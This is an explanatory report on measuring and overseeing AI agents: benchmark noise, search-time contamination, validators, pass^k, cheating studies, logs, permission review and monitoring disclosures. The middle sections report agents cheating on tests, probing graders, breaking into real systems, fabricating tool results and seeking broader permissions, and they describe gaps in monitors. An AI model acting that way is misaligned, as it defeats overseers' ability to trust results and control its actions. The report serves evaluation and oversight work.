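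Other gaps come from how well the harness connects to the test. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses used a different version of a program than the grader did. Agents lost 13 runs because they rebuilt a component with their version and the grader then crashed.

Adding tasks reduces luck but doesn't remove the effect of the harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this with a reliability between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the ranking of models would stay the same under new conditions. With an unlimited number of tasks and n harnesses, the reliability is

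σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MH² / n)

Here σ_M² is the variation between models, and σ_MH² is the variation that comes from some models suiting some harnesses better. If σ_MH² is half of σ_M², a test with one harness can't exceed 0.67 however many tasks it has. With three harnesses, the limit is 0.86.

Across 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard's order is therefore a much more reliable guide for a company buying a finished agent than for one buying only the model.

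*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), however, finds that a new harness changes scores but roughly preserves the order of the agents. Both results can hold if a harness rarely lifts a weak model above a much stronger one but often reorders models with similar scores. The top three models on ShellBench, for instance, are only 1.1 points apart.

### Changing only the computing resources

An agent's score can change even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran a Claude model on this benchmark under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

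Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of runs that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, the score rose faster than the crashes fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory.

In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some models start by installing a lot of data-science software, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code for the task. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The test therefore favours agents that use little memory when the limit is strict, and agents that can use heavy tools when it is generous.

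The effect was only 1.5 points on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, memory and processing power for version 4.0.

Faulty tasks can affect an agent's score more than the hardware does. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking almost unchanged.

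### Finding the answers during the test

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds a test's questions or answers online while taking the test. The answer arrives in a tool result, unlike contamination from training, which can show up as success without tools. An answer copied from a leaked answer key can meet all four conditions for grounding, but the score doesn't measure the medical reasoning or programming the test was meant to assess.

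In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the software bug from GitHub 71% of the time. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a study from June, distinguish three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search returns addresses that point to the test or to sites that host such tests, such as a dataset page on Hugging Face.
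- **Question-context leakage:** a page contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** a page contains both the question and its correct answer.

Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent was tested on six sets of medical questions. The first level of leakage was identified by patterns in web addresses, the second by shared wording, and the third by a language model. In the table, "answer found" means that the answer was explicitly leaked, and the last two columns compare questions with and without leaked metadata.

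| Question set | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when answer found | Accuracy without leaked metadata | Accuracy with leaked metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 94.9% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 | 97.6% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 73.9% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 3 | 100% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
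| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

Wang and colleagues report over 95% accuracy once the agent finds an answer, regardless of difficulty. This is roughly true for four of the question sets, but not for MedXpertQA or Medbullets. Some pages list the answer options in a different order from the test, which can mislead the agent at first.

Leaked metadata went with higher scores on four sets and lower scores on two. On those two, the questions with leakage may have been harder to begin with. The agent may search longer when a question is hard, and a longer search has more chances to return a page about the test. On other sets, questions with distinctive wording may be easier to research and more likely to bring up the test's own pages. Wang and colleagues assume that questions with and without leakage are equally difficult, but this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty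 from that of leakage.

The same problem affects the headline figure, an inflation of up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those without leaked metadata (20.8%). The same subtraction for MedMCQA gives minus 2.9 points, although the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of that set. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent found only three answers, so copying them could have added at most 2 points.

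Tracking the agent's answer to the same question from turn to turn is more informative. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 7.7% of the time on the turn when it found the leaked answer and 89.7% of the time one turn later. That jump also somewhat overstates the leak's effect, because turns without any answer count as wrong and the agent might have solved some of the questions later without the leak. Running every question twice, once with the pages containing the test blocked, would directly measure how much the leak inflates the score.

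Finding many of a test's answers online doesn't always raise an agent's score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

### Checking the calls as well as the answer

A grader can also accept an answer that the agent made up. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* examined a benchmark with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The benchmark's reference answers only describe the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A simple text-matching grader accepts nearly any reply that mentions Mumbai, whatever temperature it gives.

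The study replaced this grader with a validator, a program that uses no language model. It accepts a run only if all four conditions hold:

1. The agent called the right tools.
2. The calls that ran had the right arguments.
3. Any change, such as a new calendar event, is the one the user asked for.
4. The values in the answer come from the correct tool results.

On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with text matching and 5.6% with the validator. It executed no tools in 94% of these runs. The two methods' rankings of the seven tested models were also almost unrelated.

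In a second experiment, the researcher changed one argument in the agent's first tool call just before it ran. Changing London to Manchester, for example, gave the agent the weather for the wrong city. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the error rate measured by the validator rose by 22.0 points, to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the rate rose by 44.7 points.

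A panel of three AI judges recorded a rise in errors of only 2.5 points on the same pairs. The judges compared answers with the vague references and marked about two-thirds of them wrong even without the change, which left little room for more errors. With text matching, errors appeared to fall by 3.2 points.

In this experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was rarely an argument to change. Its error rate barely rose as a result, which made the model look very robust.

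Across 13 models, agents reported tool results without calling a tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. These are low estimates because the detection rule misses some such reports. Much of the problem came from the harness. It gave priority to any line that began "Final Answer", so when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the run ended before the call could execute. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which commercial models made no call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, compared with 93.5% through its built-in function calling. The harness also hid the tools' argument schemas, and showing them raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 28.2% to 54.5%.

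The models are old and the tools were simulated, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The validator could also be wrong, since the researcher wrote some of its rules while looking at the same data. It agreed only moderately with three human annotators, but the annotators had the same vague references as the AI judges. Of the 18 runs where the validator and the annotators disagreed, the correct tool results supported the validator in 16 and the annotators in none.

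This approach works only when a program can determine the correct calls and results. That is easy for a simulated calendar and much harder for a research report based on the live web. Even in this benchmark, the stored list of correct calls contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, so the validator had to derive the correct calls from the questions.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

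An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs with c successes. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

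pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the Harwick agent answers the loans question eight times and gets it right six times. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs. Every group of four includes at least one success, because only two runs failed, so pass@4 is 1. In 15 of the groups all four runs succeeded, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

A pass@4 of 1 doesn't guarantee a success in the next four runs. If p is really 0.75, all four will fail about once in 256 groups of four. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, here (6/8)^4 or about 0.32, overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an unlucky one lowers it.

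pass@k is useful when somebody can recognise the correct result, as a programmer can by running reliable tests on four attempts and keeping one that passes. The librarian who receives one number has no such check. For an agent that produces a report every month without supervision, pass^k is the relevant measure.

The usual published score is pass@1, the average success rate of a single run. It doesn't determine pass^k, the average chance that all k runs of a task succeed. GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench could mean that it always solves 62.5% of the tasks and never solves the others, in which case its pass^3 would also be 62.5%. If it instead solved each task in 62.5% of runs, its pass^3 would be 24.4%.

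The average score also varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. Some variation remained even when they set the models to choose the most probable token every time. This variation can mislead. In Liu and Han's second round with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one harness beat another by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference, but over both rounds the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

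ShellBench reduces this noise with 53,100 runs, roughly three per task for each combination of model, harness and reasoning level. The best model failed more than a third of the time. The agents worked in folders full of emails, receipts and outdated records, and a run passed only if it was both correct and safe. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among the 26,151 runs that were otherwise correct. Without the safety requirement, the overall pass rate would have been about 49% instead of 44%.

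### Cheating on tasks

Agents also pass tests by breaking the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. The term doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Every model the institute tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

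Cheating can inflate a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched for published solutions, and others read the answer from files that belonged to the test system. Strict instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

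In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some rates in the table come directly from the tracker, and others come from InternetUA's article about it, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

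| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise, and it shows that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat often. But these rates also depend on the scenarios. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents from six leading models worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. The share that cheated was 33% when the record was empty and 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. On a later problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A model that rarely cheats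 alone might therefore cheat much more often in a team.

### Signs that models recognise tests

A test is meant to predict how an agent behaves in ordinary use. If the model can tell the two apart, it may behave differently in each. Let b be some behaviour, such as cheating. The effect of recognising a test is then

P(b | task with signs of a test) − P(b | same task without them)

Some agents clearly act on information that they are being tested. AISI found models that probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the solution. In one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. InternetUA describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

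Many of these tasks are easy to recognise because the agent has to find a hidden string of characters called a flag, which people rarely ask for outside competitions and tests. A simpler possible explanation for the behaviour is that training rewarded searching for files with names like "solution", so the model does this everywhere, whether or not it distinguishes a test from real work.

Leaked benchmark metadata is even weaker evidence that an agent is looking for the test itself, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. An agent that types a medical question into a search engine will get pages that contain that question, even if nothing in its reasoning refers to a test.

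If a model recognises that it is being tested, its measured cheating rate could be too low or too high. It might cheat less because it learned to behave well when testers are watching, in which case 0.8% would understate the rate in ordinary use. It might also cheat more because, unlike most office work, a test has a grader to fool. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still recognise a new scenario by its style.

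Researchers could measure the effect by giving agents two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one taken from real work with its files and history intact. Removing every sign of a test is difficult. For example, an agent that searches the web for Harwick would find no such town, which is a strong clue that the library isn't real.

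## What people can see and stop

Tests done before an agent starts work predict its later behaviour only roughly. Once the agent is working, its users and developers depend on what they can see of each run and what they can stop.

Suppose the Harwick library service lets its agent change the database, and a librarian asks it to clear out the accounts of readers who haven't borrowed anything for five years. The agent deletes 3,120 accounts. But e-book loans are in a separate table that the agent never checked, and some of those readers borrowed an e-book last week.

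### Four records of a run

An overseer may have up to four records of what happened.

| Record | In this run | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_loan < '2021-12-05'` | Exactly what the agent requested | Whether the call worked, and why the agent made it |
| Tool results | "3120 rows deleted" | What the tool returned | Whether the result is true and complete |
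| Written reasoning | "last_loan gives each reader's latest loan." | An assumption or doubt that the model put into words | Whether the action depended on it |
| Final report | "I removed 3,120 inactive accounts." | What the agent told the user | Whether any of it happened |

Someone who knows the database could find the mistake from the call, and more easily from the reasoning. The final report doesn't show it, because the word "inactive" states the agent's assumption as fact.

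The final report is often the only record a user reads, but it is the weakest one because nothing outside the model constrains it. A call has to be exact or the database can't run it, and the result comes from the database. A false sentence in the report causes no error. A program can compare the report with the tool results, as the monitor in the fault-injection study did, but only if somebody kept the results.

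An agent's reasoning can contain information that its report omits. In the overreliance study, for example, Qwen3 models worked out correct values and then left them out of their answers. Reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In Claude Code, a second model can approve or block the agent's calls, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the calls but none of the agent's prose. Otherwise the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly agreed. The harness also removes the tool results, mainly to keep injected instructions away from the reviewer. When Anthropic restored both the prose and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. But without them, the reviewer can't tell whether a job number in a call came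 from a query or was made up.

### Do tools make a model easier to oversee?

Nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a model, but an agent's actions are pieces of text that an ordinary program has to execute. This suggests an argument that tools make a model easier to oversee:

1. Every effect the agent has passes through a recorded call.
2. The record matches what ran.
3. Someone reads the record in time.
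4. The reader can tell a bad call from a good one.
5. Therefore, people can stop the agent from doing harm.

In practice each premise holds for some harmful actions and not for others. The chance of stopping one is

P(stopped) = P(recorded) · P(accurate | recorded) · P(read in time | accurate) · P(recognised | read in time)

where each condition includes the ones before it. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so perfect logs are of little use if nobody reads them.

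**Nearly every effect an agent has passes through a recorded call**, because the model can only write text and the harness carries out the actions it requests. The main exception is the final report, which can lead a person to do something harmful without any call.

But one call can have thousands of effects. If the agent writes a 400-line program that goes through the accounts one by one and then starts it with `run_python`, the trajectory records that step as a single call. A reader who has the program's text can study it, but what the program does may depend on the data it finds or on code it downloads. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to judge what a command will actually do, so the reviewer should evaluate any program that the agent saves to a file and then runs. For Harwick, the database's own log of deletions would be a better record than the agent's trajectory.

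Many users give up the chance to check such programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

**The log should match what ran.** The harness usually writes the log, so the model's mistakes don't affect it. It should record each call when it runs, because software between the model and the tool can change the arguments, as when a researcher deliberately swapped London for Manchester. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protecting the systems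 that record them. Rein notes that agents that misbehaved have so far left plenty of evidence in their logs and reasoning.

A reader can misunderstand where a call went even when the log is accurate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A reader of the log who believed the instructions would have mistaken a real break-in for part of the exercise.

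**Someone reads it in time.** This can take months, as the same incidents show. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

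Monitoring during a run is much faster but may still be too slow. In an OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later. The run stopped two and a half hours after that, long enough for an agent to make hundreds more calls.

**The reader can tell a bad call from a good one.** A programmer might get 300 approval requests in a day. The harness waits for each answer, so the programmer can always stop a call before it runs. But spending ten seconds on each request would take 50 minutes, and nearly all of them are harmless.

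Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests probably deserve approval. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

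The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real customer database. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. Still, the testers refused only six commands that the automated reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In the Harwick request, "clear out" could similarly mean delete or archive. AI judges also make mistakes when they grade finished runs, so replacing people with a model doesn't establish the premise.

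The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one stated. Tools make an agent's actions easier to inspect than a model's internal computation, but whether anyone catches a harmful action depends mostly on whoever reads the tool calls, and their job is much easier when the calls can do less damage.

### Limiting what a call can do

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the review, and Willison would rather run agents without access to tools or data that could cause harm.

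Read-only access is the simplest such limit. Harwick's original `run_sql` tool couldn't delete an account, whatever query the model wrote. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without approval, because doing so doesn't change them. An agent with read-only access to data can still disclose it if another tool lets the agent send messages.

Narrow permissions reduce both risks. The agent that counts loans needs the dates but not the borrowers' names, so its database account could have access to only the dates. Agents don't always choose the narrowest permission. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, and the automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

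A sandbox limits what a program can reach, so nobody has to predict everything the 400-line program will do. Sandboxes need maintenance, though, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and that network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows why network access matters. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had asked for hacking and the model ran without its usual security safeguards, so we can infer little about office agents from this rate. The institute no longer switches on internet access by default in these tests.

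Approval works better when the harness asks for it rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the programmer's 300 daily requests had the same mix, asking only about irreversible calls would leave two or three. People may well read three requests more carefully than 300. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of individual requests, although they may often reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

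The harness first has to identify the irreversible calls, and automated review can help. Anthropic uses two passes. The first is fast and errs toward blocking, but it still missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases. It also wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees. The second pass reasons about the calls the first one blocked. Adding it cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed dangerous actions to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate after both passes could be from about 9% to 30%.

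At these rates, most blocks are mistakes. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, 10,000 calls contain ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer would block about eight of them along with about 40 harmless calls. A mistaken block does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user or, if no user is present, ends the run.

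Review after a call can't prevent the call, but the reviewer can consider the whole trajectory. The searches that found the break-ins were of this kind. Such a review is in time only if

t_review < t_irreversible

where t_review is when someone finds the problem and t_irreversible is when it becomes too late to reverse the damage.

Undo delays t_irreversible, the time after which an action can't be reversed. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without calling the reviewer, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can compare or restore them. In Harwick, the agent could mark accounts as closed and the database could delete them 30 days later, so an e-book reader who found their account closed in that time could get it back. A sent email or a stolen password can't be undone, so calls that could lead to either still need a check beforehand.

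### How much people supervise agents

People grant agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

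Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently, by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users mostly interrupt for ordinary reasons. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

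Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. The Harwick agent detected none about the loans column, so it would not have asked.

Among the business customers' tool calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified each call on its own, so it could have missed checks elsewhere in a customer's system. Agents that make more calls also count for more in these percentages.

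Those figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and practice has changed since. By August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. On 14 August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

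Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so different tasks could explain part of the gap, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. The company still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when they involve important changes to live systems.

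### What developers disclose about their own agents

AI companies use agents heavily in their own work, often with access to valuable code and computers. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors this use. It covers automated review of agents' actions after they happen, tests of that review, sandboxes, software that blocks actions, and reviews of code changes.

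The company cites these safeguards in arguing that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers don't want. It considers the safeguards likely to limit catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to limit such harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected.

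Some agent activity goes unmonitored. Anthropic disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR estimated OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the activity of the company's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

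METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They think the report is far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubt that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

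METR thinks monitoring supports the safety claim only modestly. This matters more as models improve, because the claim also relies on the models' limited ability, which is the only part of the argument that progress in AI directly removes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR researchers the same access to its systems as employees, so later reviews may have more evidence. METR had already attempted a broader assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google,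 Meta and OpenAI.

### Official standards in late 2026

In the United States, official work on agents consists largely of voluntary guidance and drafts. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices. It uses "super intelligence" for what most people call advanced AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may use it too.

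Several practices match the premises of the oversight argument. Organisations should monitor agents for unexpected activity, check and secure the monitors themselves, keep evidence, and be able to shut an agent down. Before restarting it, they should verify that their containment works. The last three practices are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

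The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. An agent that obeys a malicious web page doesn't fit this definition, because an attacker did instruct it. Harwick would therefore need to prepare for prompt injection separately, even if it followed all ten practices.

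NIST is also working on how to identify agents and decide what each may do. If an agent has no identity of its own and uses a librarian's login, it has all the librarian's permissions, and nobody can tell from the database log which of them deleted the accounts. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes an early concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, and NIST's plans to hear from companies in finance, health care and education. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series, continued this work in October. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on agents and defences against them, and it is accepting comments until 18 December.
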